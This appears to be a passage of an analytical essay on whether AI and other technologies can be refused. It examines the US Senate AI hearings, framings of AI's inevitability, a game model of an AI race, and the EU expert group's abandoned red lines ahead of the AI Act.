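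Proposals for new land ranged from 2,000 hectares to none. VERM concluded that there was general agreement on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018. The non-governmental organisations involved disagreed, saying that harbour companies used their land inefficiently because it was cheaper to expand than to clean up polluted sites. The participants had no direct part in the final decision, which was to build. The decision included studies of whether some polluting activities could move out of the harbour, which Schot says would never have happened without the open process. In a survey, 71% of participants said that citizens had little influence on the outcome.

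Rotterdam shows that a participatory process can include the question of whether to build, and that a government can hear the case against building and still go ahead. This was a decision rather than a nondecision. The doubtful step was VERM's report of general agreement, which gave a figure for the shortage and obscured a dispute about need. The figure is also the midpoint of the proposals, and whether or not VERM chose it as a compromise, any compromise between building and not building would still mean building something.

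### Opening up and closing down

Stirling distinguishes appraisal (the studies, consultations and workshops that inform a choice) from commitment (the choice itself, such as a contract, a law or a subsidy). In *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (Stirling, 2008), he argues that public participation can be framed to justify a favoured choice as easily as expert analysis can. If a city signs a contract for cameras in March and holds design workshops in May, the workshops can only address how to use the cameras, however open the discussion is.

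An appraisal closes down a choice when it gives decision makers a single recommendation, and opens one up when it sets out how the options compare under different assumptions and values. Citizens' panels and technical studies can each do either. For the invented council, a panel that closed the choice down might recommend deployment with public notice. A panel that opened it up might report that this option looks best to people who trust the police to follow the rules, and that no deployment looks best to those who do not. The council would still have to choose, but it could not present its decision as what the public wanted.

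Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, distinguishes three reasons sponsors have for consulting the public. The *normative* reason is that a fair and open process is right in itself. The *substantive* reason is that consultation leads to better outcomes. The *instrumental* reason is that consultation helps to win trust or acceptance for an outcome the sponsor already favours. He warns that official, invited exercises can shut down debate by aiming for consensus.

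Stirling only partly supports those who want to bring back the question of "whether". He thinks that a plain yes or no also hides choices, and that "which way?" and "who says?" often matter more. His example is food, where people argue for or against genetically modified crops as if there were no alternatives. Plant breeders produced flood-tolerant "scuba rice" without transferring genes between species, and better storage, land reform and eating less meat could also help feed people. Listing such alternatives makes refusal easier to defend, because rejecting one path no longer means doing nothing. But he insists that a decision not to innovate has its own advantages, drawbacks and uncertainties, and that even the best innovation needs some closing down of options before anyone can carry it out.

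Stirling also doubts that big changes of direction begin with invitations to participate. *Which Way?* (Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre, 2018) argues that some of the most important changes came from social movements rather than orderly policy debates, and mentions nineteenth-century city sewers as an example. Danish activists in the 1970s opposed nuclear power and, uninvited, helped to create the early wind industry.

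### The empty quadrant

CTA influenced a later policy movement called responsible innovation, which asks researchers and firms to anticipate harms, involve the public and respond to what they learn. It spread through European research funding in the 2010s. De Saille and Medvecky noticed in *Innovation for a steady state* (2016) that its proponents often introduced it with a two-by-two matrix.

| | Innovation | Stagnation |
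|---|---|---|
| **Responsible** | The goal | Largely unmentioned |
| **Irresponsible** | Harm from careless innovation | Harm from failing to innovate |

Proponents warned against both cells in the bottom row and recommended the top left, but almost nobody discussed the top right. De Saille and Medvecky attribute this gap to an economic definition of innovation as bringing something new to market, and to the assumption that growth is good. On this view, slowing down looks like failure by default. They note that even Freecycle, a network through which people give away things they no longer need, might count as irresponsible because it could reduce sales.

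They use "responsible stagnation" to mean deliberately slowing, changing or stopping a line of innovation because of reasonable concerns, without necessarily stalling the economy. One of their examples is the European Union's rules on animal experiments, which require researchers to replace, reduce and refine them. Another is the pause in recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted until researchers met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safe conditions for continuing. These cases show that stopping one line of work need not stop a whole field. They are weaker evidence that responsible innovation can allow for lasting refusal, because the DNA work resumed and animal experiments continue.

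### The case for asking "how"

CTA's defenders can reply that a small group of outsiders has the most influence at the design stage. Changing a drawing is much cheaper than changing a factory, and a campaign that insists on stopping a product may end up with neither a ban nor a better product. CTA also allows a project to be stopped, as the year of debate in Rotterdam shows, but it doesn't require anyone to consider stopping. A stage gate does, because it is a point in a project at which someone must decide whether to continue, as happened before researchers cancelled SPICE, a British geoengineering field test.

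Refusing a technology can also hurt people. In *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* (2014), a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones argues that humanity depends on technology for survival but cannot go on depending on the technology it has. He cites the Haber-Bosch process, which uses large amounts of fossil fuel to make nitrogen fertiliser. By one estimate, more than half the world's population would starve without it. Jones concludes that people need new sources of low-carbon energy and that failing to develop them would be irresponsible. This is a strong argument against stopping innovation in general, but it has little bearing on a particular use, such as face-matching on city streets, where someone would have to show who suffers without it. Jones also wants the public to help steer innovation.

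Reason goes further, arguing that if the public had been able to refuse new technologies, it would have refused many that people now value. In a 1902 postcard poll of New York residents, 95% of those who replied opposed raising the speed limit for cars from eight to ten miles an hour. A 1969 survey found that most Americans thought babies conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would be "against God's will". One month after the first such birth, in 1978, 60% approved of the technique. On this view, people cannot know what they think of a technology until someone has used it, so asking "whether" too early lets them block it because of current prejudices.

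The IVF figures are good evidence that early opinion can change quickly. They do not show that it usually changes towards approval, because the essay's examples are technologies that turned out well. Stirling's list of mistakes, which includes asbestos and thalidomide, is selective in the opposite direction. The American government's moratorium in the 1970s covered only federal funding for IVF research, and the first birth took place in England, so one country could hold back while another tested the technology.

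*The Luddites' Veto*, an essay in *Reason*, also conflicts with de Saille and Medvecky's account of responsible innovation. It calls the movement a cover for a veto and cites them among its proponents. Yet they wrote their article because the movement had so little to say about stopping. Their position is the essay's best evidence of a threat to innovation, but most proponents had avoided it.

Citizen discussions about self-driving cars provide a counterexample to the charge that public participation replaces "whether" with "how." Axelle Van Wynsberghe and Ângela Guimarães Pereira, who ran the discussions, reported in 2021 that participants wanted to prioritize walking and cycling and questioned whether driverless vehicles were the right answer to their transport problems. Reason objects that few people had ridden in a driverless car, and that older and disabled passengers in a Phoenix-area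 trial found the cars safe and convenient and made trips they would not otherwise have made.

Both findings can be true, since a passenger may enjoy the ride and still want a city with fewer cars. A limited trial would let people learn from experience, as Reason wants, and leave time to stop before the technology becomes entrenched, as Collingridge wanted. It can do both only if the city has not already committed to what comes after the trial.

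## Which arguments make AI deployment look already decided?

Some arguments about AI imply that there is no decision left to make. While chairing a United States Senate hearing on AI in July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned the experts who wanted to pause its development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen" (quoted in Leach 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. He predicted that nobody would impose a pause but did not say that one would be a bad idea, and he sat in a body that could have tried to impose it.

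An inevitability claim is the assertion that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. Legislators have little reason to debate refusing the technology if the claim is true, but if it is false, or true only of some other technology, they may stop considering refusal without anyone having argued against it.

### Six Senate hearings

Blumenthal's remark comes from "Oversight of AI", a series of six hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by employer and interest group, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos on the assumptions about AI that speakers shared. She drew on Lukes's idea that power can shape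 what people want, and on the political theorist Langdon Winner's work on how beliefs about technology affect how societies govern it.

Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. The first is that AI will bring vast benefits. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said his company hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. Blumenthal later named curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. The second is that AI is inevitable. The third, which she calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies build technology that carries American values and that rival countries will compete for dominance.

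Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and in one place that the industry supplied ten of sixteen. Her methods section and appendix both give 21 witnesses. The count of 21 is right, because the published records and transcripts of four hearings list 13 people, and the appendix names four more for each of the other two. Two of those lists come from Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, and Hendrix (2024). The appendix classes eight of the 21 as purely technology industry, three as partly linked to it and two as formerly in it. Industry's share is 38% on the narrowest count and 62% on the widest, which includes the people who had left. "Overwhelmingly" fits the first three hearings better, because five of their nine witnesses came from technology companies and two more had a partial link.

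Leach appears to have coded the testimony alone. She gives representative quotations rather than counts, so readers cannot tell how often speakers contradicted the three assumptions. She also covers only one subcommittee during one Congress, when Democrats held the Senate majority. Her quotations are good evidence that senators repeated industry's assumptions, but they do not show that those assumptions decided what the Senate did.

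People can expect vast benefits from AI and still favor waiting. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the subcommittee that AI able to match people across most tasks could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, yet he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Suppose a technology would bring equal benefits every year for fifty years, and a serious failure at the start would lose all of them. A year's delay would lose a fiftieth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of failure by more than about two percentage points. This calculation leaves out patients the technology would have cured during that year. Someone who thinks failure very unlikely would reject the delay on its merits, without treating deployment as already decided.

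Speakers in the hearings also relied on four common phrases or lines of argument, which differ in what they leave people free to choose.

| Framing | What drops out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "The genie is out of the bottle" | Pausing or refusing development | Managing the effects |
| "Regulate uses, not the technology" | Declining to build or release a general-purpose model | Banning particular uses |
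| "Balance innovation and safety" | Stopping altogether | Adding or removing safeguards |
| "If we do not, China will" | Holding back alone, and often holding back by agreement | Safeguards that cost little time |

### "The genie is out of the bottle"

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, because companies and researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could send the software across the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, in May 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", and gave the example of machines that could substantially improve themselves, which did not exist then. Leach does not quote this reply, but it appears in the official record, the Senate Judiciary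 Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Dally's point holds for software already in circulation, because nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied. But as Marcus pointed out, it doesn't hold for future systems, which a company can still decline to build or release.

When Altman explained why OpenAI releases its models, he left out the option of not releasing them. He said gradual release gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and decide what rules it needs, while building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. Leach calls this a false choice, since both courses end in release. She is right about the passage, but elsewhere in the hearing Altman did allow for non-deployment. He proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, and tests that a model would have to pass before deployment.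 He also said yes when Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid certain capabilities outright.

At the first hearing, Senator Josh Hawley also asked all three witnesses whether they supported a six-month pause. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he would rather halt deployment until developers had good safety cases. Altman objected to a fixed-length pause because he did not know what would happen when the six months ended, and he preferred audits and safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. By the four-part test for a nondecision, these exchanges are evidence against exclusion, at least at that hearing, because a senator raised the option and Altman gave reasons that concerned the proposal itself.

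Blumenthal's prediction two months later is a better candidate, because "it won't happen" is not a reason against a pause. He dismissed a general pause but left room to ban some uses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I* volume (2024) records an opening statement in which he called AI's development "inexorable" and also proposed licences for high-risk development and legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare.

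The subcommittee also heard a witness dispute that AI deployment is inevitable. According to Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog asked senators at the third hearing to prohibit emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). In *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence*, Hartzog adds that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether particular systems should exist. Leach lists him as a witness but does not quote him. His testimony weakens her picture of agreement and shows that senators could not have overlooked the case for refusal.

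### "Regulate uses, not the technology"

At the first hearing, Montgomery asked Congress for what IBM calls precision regulation, meaning rules for deploying AI in specific situations, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. There is a good case for this, because the same model can draft a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and a law that treated both uses alike would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Her approach also allows bans on particular uses. She pointed out that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would outlaw some uses as too dangerous.

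But under that approach, legislators never decide whether a company should build or release the underlying model. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that looking at uses would be enough, since the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud. A ban on a use works when the user is a police department that obeys the law, but it works badly against a fraudster, who may be easier to stop by limiting what the model can do.

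Unlike IBM, Altman suggested requiring a licence for any model above a threshold of computing power or, preferably, capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. This would regulate the technology before anyone had put it to a particular use.

Rules on how AI is used also depend on somebody noticing the use. In the hypothetical city where staff gradually went from using AI to summarise letters to using it to rank benefit claims, a law against ranking claims by machine would help only if an official noticed the change.

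### "Balance innovation and safety"

In his opening statement at the first hearing, Hawley asked whether the country would "strike that balance" between innovation and moral responsibility. Montgomery said that Congress could reduce the risks without hindering innovation and need not "slam the brakes". In July, Blumenthal said that not stifling innovation "has to be an objective".

Weighing benefits against harms can lead to refusal if the harms are larger, but not if the people doing the weighing have already agreed that innovation must continue, because then they are only choosing safeguards. Suppose street cameras would bring a city benefits worth 10 and harms worth 30, and that all the available safeguards together would cut the harms to 15. A council asked to balance innovation and safety would adopt every safeguard and could believe it had been strict, but the city would still be worse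 off by 5 than without the cameras.

The phrase also makes an objection to one product sound like an objection to progress. Leach retells Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester. University of California researchers developed the machine, which made large farms more efficient, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. A farm workers' organisation sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the opponents as "antitechnology", although they objected to who had paid for one machine and who had gained from it.

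People who call for balance can fairly reply that refusing to deploy AI has downsides too. That is a reason to include refusal in the comparison, so that its downsides can be seen alongside those of the other options.

### "If we do not, China will"

When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new AI agency, Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Other speakers cited China as an example of how not to govern. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, told the fifth hearing that copying China's state-driven regulation would seriously harm the public. These two uses of China are hard to reconcile, because if the Chinese government heavily restricts its own AI companies, American restraint would put the US at less of a disadvantage than the race argument assumes.

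When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, the Commerce Committee had titled its hearing "Winning the AI Race" (Altman, 2025). He and three other technology executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025). Two years earlier, he had wanted a federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). The committee, its majority party and the political climate had all changed, so the hearing does not show that talk of a race changed his mind. But a committee that asks how to win a race will tend to treat a licence requirement as a disadvantage.

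The race argument applies only when a rival's deployment makes it more harmful to hold back, as it might with military systems or AI that speeds up research. Milwaukee's residents, by contrast, are not harmed if police in Shanghai keep using facial recognition after Milwaukee's police stop using it.

### A race between two countries

A simple invented game shows what follows when restraint has a downside. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a powerful AI system or deploy it, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

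| | B holds | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by holding back. A does better by deploying in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both deploy and get 1 each. They would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

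Here the forecast that the other side will deploy is correct, and appeals to trust won't change it. But the forecast depends on the payoffs. Suppose a treaty or a domestic law imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any country that deploys. Deploying then yields 2.5 if the other country holds and −0.5 if it deploys, while holding still yields 3 and 0, so both countries hold. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because without one, deploying gains exactly 1 whatever the other country does.

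The penalty must also be larger when violations are less likely to be caught. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, it must exceed 2, because a country will expect to escape it half the time. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10. A country that says "if we do not, they will" may therefore have a good reason not to hold back alone and an equally good reason to negotiate over inspection.

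In the second version of the game, each country gets 4 if both hold and 3 if it deploys while the other holds. The other payoffs stay the same. The new payoffs would be realistic if the system were dangerous enough to threaten the country that built it, so that being the only one to deploy was worse than nobody having it.

| | B holds | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A deploys** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

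A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold. Let *q* be that probability. Holding gives A an average of 4*q*, and deploying gives 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Holding is better when 4*q* is greater than 1 + 2*q*, so when *q* is above one half.

Suppose A's government thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold. Holding is worth 2.4 on average and deploying 2.2, so A holds. Then advisers persuade it that B is racing ahead, and its estimate falls to 40%. Holding is now worth 1.6 and deploying 1.8, so A deploys. If B reasons the same way about A, it deploys too, and each side gets 1 instead of the 4 it could have had. The advisers' warning would then look like a successful forecast, although it came true because people believed it, and B might have held if A had.

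Which game real governments are playing is uncertain. Officials who see AI mainly as a source of military or commercial advantage are playing something like the first, while those who fear losing control of it are closer to the second. Two governments may also disagree about which game they are in. But in either game, every country is better off if all of them hold back than if all of them deploy, so an argument against one country holding back alone does not count against an agreement to hold back together.

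### A moratorium on regulation

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states and local governments, with some exceptions, from enforcing laws regulating AI for a period of ten years. Supporters called the clause a moratorium and defended it with the race argument and complaints about differing state rules. It would have halted regulation while leaving companies free to deploy AI. A state that wanted to forbid the sale of emotion-recognition software to employers could still have passed such a law but probably could not have enforced it.

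The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214, without a separate vote on the AI clause. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025, the senators voted on the clause separately and removed it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

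Like the invented council, the two votes illustrate that a narrow majority for a package need not mean a majority for each part of it. The Senate's near-unanimous vote is also a poor measure of opinion, because several senators had backed a shorter version until a compromise collapsed the night before, and Cruz himself voted for removal once defeat was certain.

After an attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states could still pass AI laws.

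The clause failed after opponents secured a separate vote on it. If it had survived, it would have been a clear example of how people who control the rules can stop a demand, because it would have taken the subject away from the bodies most willing to consider it.

### Forecasts of doom, plenty and injustice

Belief in inevitability extends beyond the Senate and industry. Powell and McKelvey took part in policy consultations in Britain and Canada, and in *AI policymaking as drama* they name inevitability and hype among the dominant messages that emerged. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that even opposing sides in the debate over AI risk describe AI's future as largely fixed.

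Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to kill or disempower humanity unless governments stop its development. The investor Marc Andreessen argues in a 2023 manifesto that technology and free markets will bring abundance if regulators keep out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) says that AI will entrench existing inequalities unless affected communities gain power over it. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts on their vision of the future, their social values, the role they give technology, and how much each camp thinks people can change. They conclude that all three texts are deterministic, and that only DAIR's centres on refusal, the idea that not building something can be a principled choice.

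The label "deterministic" covers two different claims. One is a conditional forecast, like a doctor's warning that a patient will die without an operation, which she gives because she wants the patient to have it. MIRI makes this kind of forecast to argue for a global "off switch", a form of non-development that would stop far more than DAIR's refusal of particular harmful systems. The other claim is that AI is coming whatever governments do, which leaves them nothing to decide except how to adapt. Treating both claims as determinism hides the fact that MIRI and DAIR each keep some form of refusal possible.

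Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that the three texts they study are a snapshot and cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers. They propose pragmatic governance, which would rely on pilot projects, records of actual harm and repeated revision. This would make it easier to withdraw a system that had gone wrong, but it would be less help to someone who objects before the first pilot, because much of the evidence it calls for comes from systems already in use. They recognise a related objection, that some catastrophes might be impossible to observe until it was too late, but do not resolve it.

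### When "it will happen anyway" is a sound forecast

The argument that refusal is futile is sometimes correct. This depends largely on how many people could build the technology, how easily others could copy it, and whether anyone could check that the rest were holding back.

The number of developers matters because non-deployment may fail if even one of them deploys. If two developers each have a 90% chance of holding back and decide independently, there is an 81% chance that both will. With ten developers, the chance that all of them hold back falls to about 35%. The chance is higher if a law or a shared fear leads them to make the same choice, and lower if each becomes more likely to deploy after hearing that another might.

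Model weights are easy to copy, so one defection is permanent. A ban in one country will not remove copies of an open-weight model elsewhere. As in the race game, verification matters because nobody can penalise a violation that nobody detects. A country that cannot see what its rival is doing will also more readily believe the worst.

Dally's claim meets all three conditions for algorithms that researchers have already published. The most advanced systems were different, at least in 2023. Altman told the first hearing that international standards were workable, though the idea sounded impractical, because these systems were expensive, few processors were competitive and America had power over the companies in the chip supply chain. This could change, as Altman also noted that a licensing threshold based on computing power might have to come down as more efficient methods put the same capability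 within reach of more people.

A sound forecast of what will happen worldwide may be little guide to a particular decision. We can safely predict that some employers somewhere will use software to infer their workers' emotions. A state can still forbid the practice, just as legislators ban burglary without expecting to end it, and workers there would gain some protection even if employers elsewhere carried on.

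## What happened when European experts tried to write red lines for AI?

Since February 2025, employers in the European Union may not track their workers' emotions with webcams or voice recognition. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* describes this and several other bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. Some of these bans cover uses that two members of an expert group had listed as red lines in 2018. The group dropped the phrase "red lines" and published a list of "critical concerns" instead. One draft leaked, the group published another, and members later spoke to reporters, so there is enough evidence to apply the four-part test for a nondecision.

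### The group and its list

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. It asked the 52 members for ethics guidelines for people who build and deploy AI, and for recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group, points out in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and that expert groups cannot make binding rules.

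Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining the red lines. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta report on interviews with Metzinger and other members. After several workshops, Metzinger and Bergmann had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind practised in China, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

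Klöver and Fanta count 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations brings the total to 26, half the group. They also count four experts in ethics and ten organisations that work on consumer protection and civil rights. Metzinger's slides on the European Parliament's website divide the group into 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Those figures add up to 52, so the slides must include the lobbying associations under academia or civil society.

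Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, thought industry dominated the group. The software company SAP had links to three members: its own AI expert, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

### From "should not happen" to "critical concerns"

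The law firm Freshfields, which took part in the group's workshops, described a leaked early draft in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. That draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". On 18 December 2018 the group published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (AI HLEG, 2018) for consultation, and the equivalent section was called "Critical concerns raised by AI". The members wrote that they had not agreed on how much concern the listed areas raised, and asked the public for its views.

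The final guidelines followed on 8 April 2019. The table compares the December draft with the final text, using quotations and descriptions from Smuha and from Klöver and Fanta.

| Subject | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling things out | "due care should be given to what should not be done with AI" | A system "should not proceed in that form" if no trade-off is ethically acceptable |
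| Conflicts between principles | Developers should communicate and document trade-offs | Developers should weigh and document trade-offs, but some rights "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise" |
| Place of the listed uses | In the chapter on ethical purpose | Among the examples in the last section |
| Conscious, morally independent or self-improving AI | In the main text, as unlikely but potentially very harmful | In a footnote, which adds that many members considered such risks unrealistic |

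Klöver and Fanta report that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. The section on red lines was already gone by December, so the more than 500 comments on the draft cannot explain its removal. The public never saw an official list of forbidden uses. Respondents could still ask for a ban, but the group had asked them how worrying the uses were.

By December the entries also had conditions. The entry on citizen scoring covered scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights", and the group suggested transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out. The group had "strong concerns" about facial recognition where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified it. It supported the European Parliament's call for a binding legal position on autonomous weapons, but also noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage.

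Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document." The final guidelines describe certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. They also state that a system should not be developed or deployed if there is no acceptable trade-off. Metzinger concedes in his slides that such situations can exist.

However, the guidelines do not connect this rule to any particular use. A red line on citizen scoring would have ruled it out in advance for every company. Under the April text, each company judges its own system, and the words "in that form" imply that it may try another. A company that wanted to sell a scoring system could add an opt-out, conclude that the trade-off was now acceptable, and be following the guidelines as it understood them.

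### Who took the phrase out?

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that many industry representatives had pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and said she made sure that AI came off well and that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

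DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), her public statement on the day the guidelines came out, does not mention red lines. She called the guidelines a breakthrough by a very diverse group that had worked hard to find consensus, and welcomed the plan to test their checklist in real organisations before finalising it. Another member, the policy researcher Andrea Renda, also praised the testing in a Forbes article reproduced in Currier's *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

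Smuha stresses that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no one set of members could impose its views on the rest. That holds for adding text, but a determined minority can get a prohibition removed by holding up the document, since keeping it requires everyone's agreement or at least their silence. The group's rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but a group trying to avoid a vote has a strong incentive to drop whatever its members disagree about.

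People who wanted red lines had some bargaining power too. Under the rules, any member could publish a dissenting opinion instead of signing, and a refusal by one of the four ethicists would have embarrassed the Commission. Nobody used this right. Metzinger signed, and in an op-ed published when the guidelines came out, he called them a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world. Haggstrom had worked with him on passages that the group did not adopt. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Haggstrom shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his praise for the text's grounding in European values.

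Academics as well as industry pushed for deletions. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the passage on long-term risks stayed in. In that passage, Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become independent or conscious. Metzinger agreed that this was very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore. Smuha writes that the group argued about this until the last hour of its last meeting. She adds that members' positions on artificial general intelligence, and on whether to include a principle of doing good, often did not follow the interests they represented. Her remark is about those two topics, so it does not contradict what Metzinger and Pachl said about red lines.

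### Ethics washing

Metzinger called what had happened "ethics washing", which his slides define as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Wagner had already used the term in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, which also proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics initiative seriously. DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* lists the conditions, which include early involvement of everyone concerned, independent external oversight, and a clear account of how the commitments relate to the law.

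The expert group did fairly well on involvement. It improved on the law after people complained that the December draft blurred ethics and legal duties. A small legal task force went through the text to separate them, and the group repeated that its guidelines did not replace regulation. Oversight was the weak point, because the guidelines were voluntary and companies faced no legal consequences for breaking them.

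The accusation is also about delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped working on legal recommendations in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late. They point out that this gave DIGITALEUROPE's members more time without binding rules. The pause delayed the recommendations only slightly. The December draft said they were due in May 2019, and the group published them on 26 June.

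Smuha replies that the Commission never suspended new regulation, that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. The Commission produced a policy paper in that time but did not propose a law until April 2021. Nobody can say whether the proposal would have come sooner without the guidelines. The evidence that companies intended a delay is mostly Metzinger's interpretation of their behaviour, which he saw first-hand but as a member of the losing side.

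### Three more chances

In his op-ed, extracts of which appear in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger wrote that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. The expert group partly reversed course before then. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group's June 2019 recommendations opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and citizen scoring. Bonefeld-Dahl, the lobbyist whom Pachl blamed for removing "red lines" from the guidelines, had shared responsibility with Pachl for drafting these recommendations.

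Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reported that Fanny Hidvegi, a panel member from the digital rights organisation Access Now, criticised the document for lacking "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms".

On 19 February 2020, the new Commission published its White Paper on AI, which set out policy options ahead of a law. A draft had leaked the month before, amid criticism of EU funding for questionable AI projects, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission draft white paper on AI regulatory options leaked amid criticism*. The draft considered a three-to-five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public places while officials worked out how to assess and manage its risks. Its drafters thought this would be far-reaching and might hamper the technology's development and uptake, and they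 preferred to rely on existing data protection law.

The published paper left out the temporary ban. It announced a European debate about which circumstances, if any, might justify such use, so permanent refusal remained possible. Officials had considered a moratorium and had a reason for rejecting it, but the public could examine that reason only because someone leaked the draft.

In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had prepared the White Paper without direct input from the group, whose members read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists had been a fig leaf. The Commission says the group's recommendations served as a resource for the White Paper and other initiatives. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials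 could have read the 2019 recommendations without consulting the group.

The next chance was the AI Act. The table follows the four uses that Klöver and Fanta report from Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

| Use | December 2018 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Support for Parliament's call for a binding position | Outside the Act if the purpose is solely military |
| Citizen scoring | Transparency and, ideally, an opt-out | Public and private bodies may not score people using unrelated personal data |
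| Identification by facial recognition | "Strong concerns" unless clearly justified | Police may not use it live in public places, with exceptions |
| AI in disguise | People should know, or be able to check, that they are dealing with AI | No ban, but a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |

Only the red line on citizen scoring returned in something close to its original form, and even that ban depends on how the scoring works. Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* gives the example of ranking people by their likelihood of defaulting on a loan, which is unlawful if the score uses their origin, skin colour or behaviour on social networks.

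Article 5 also forbids practices outside those four. Police may not use facial features or personal characteristics alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV.

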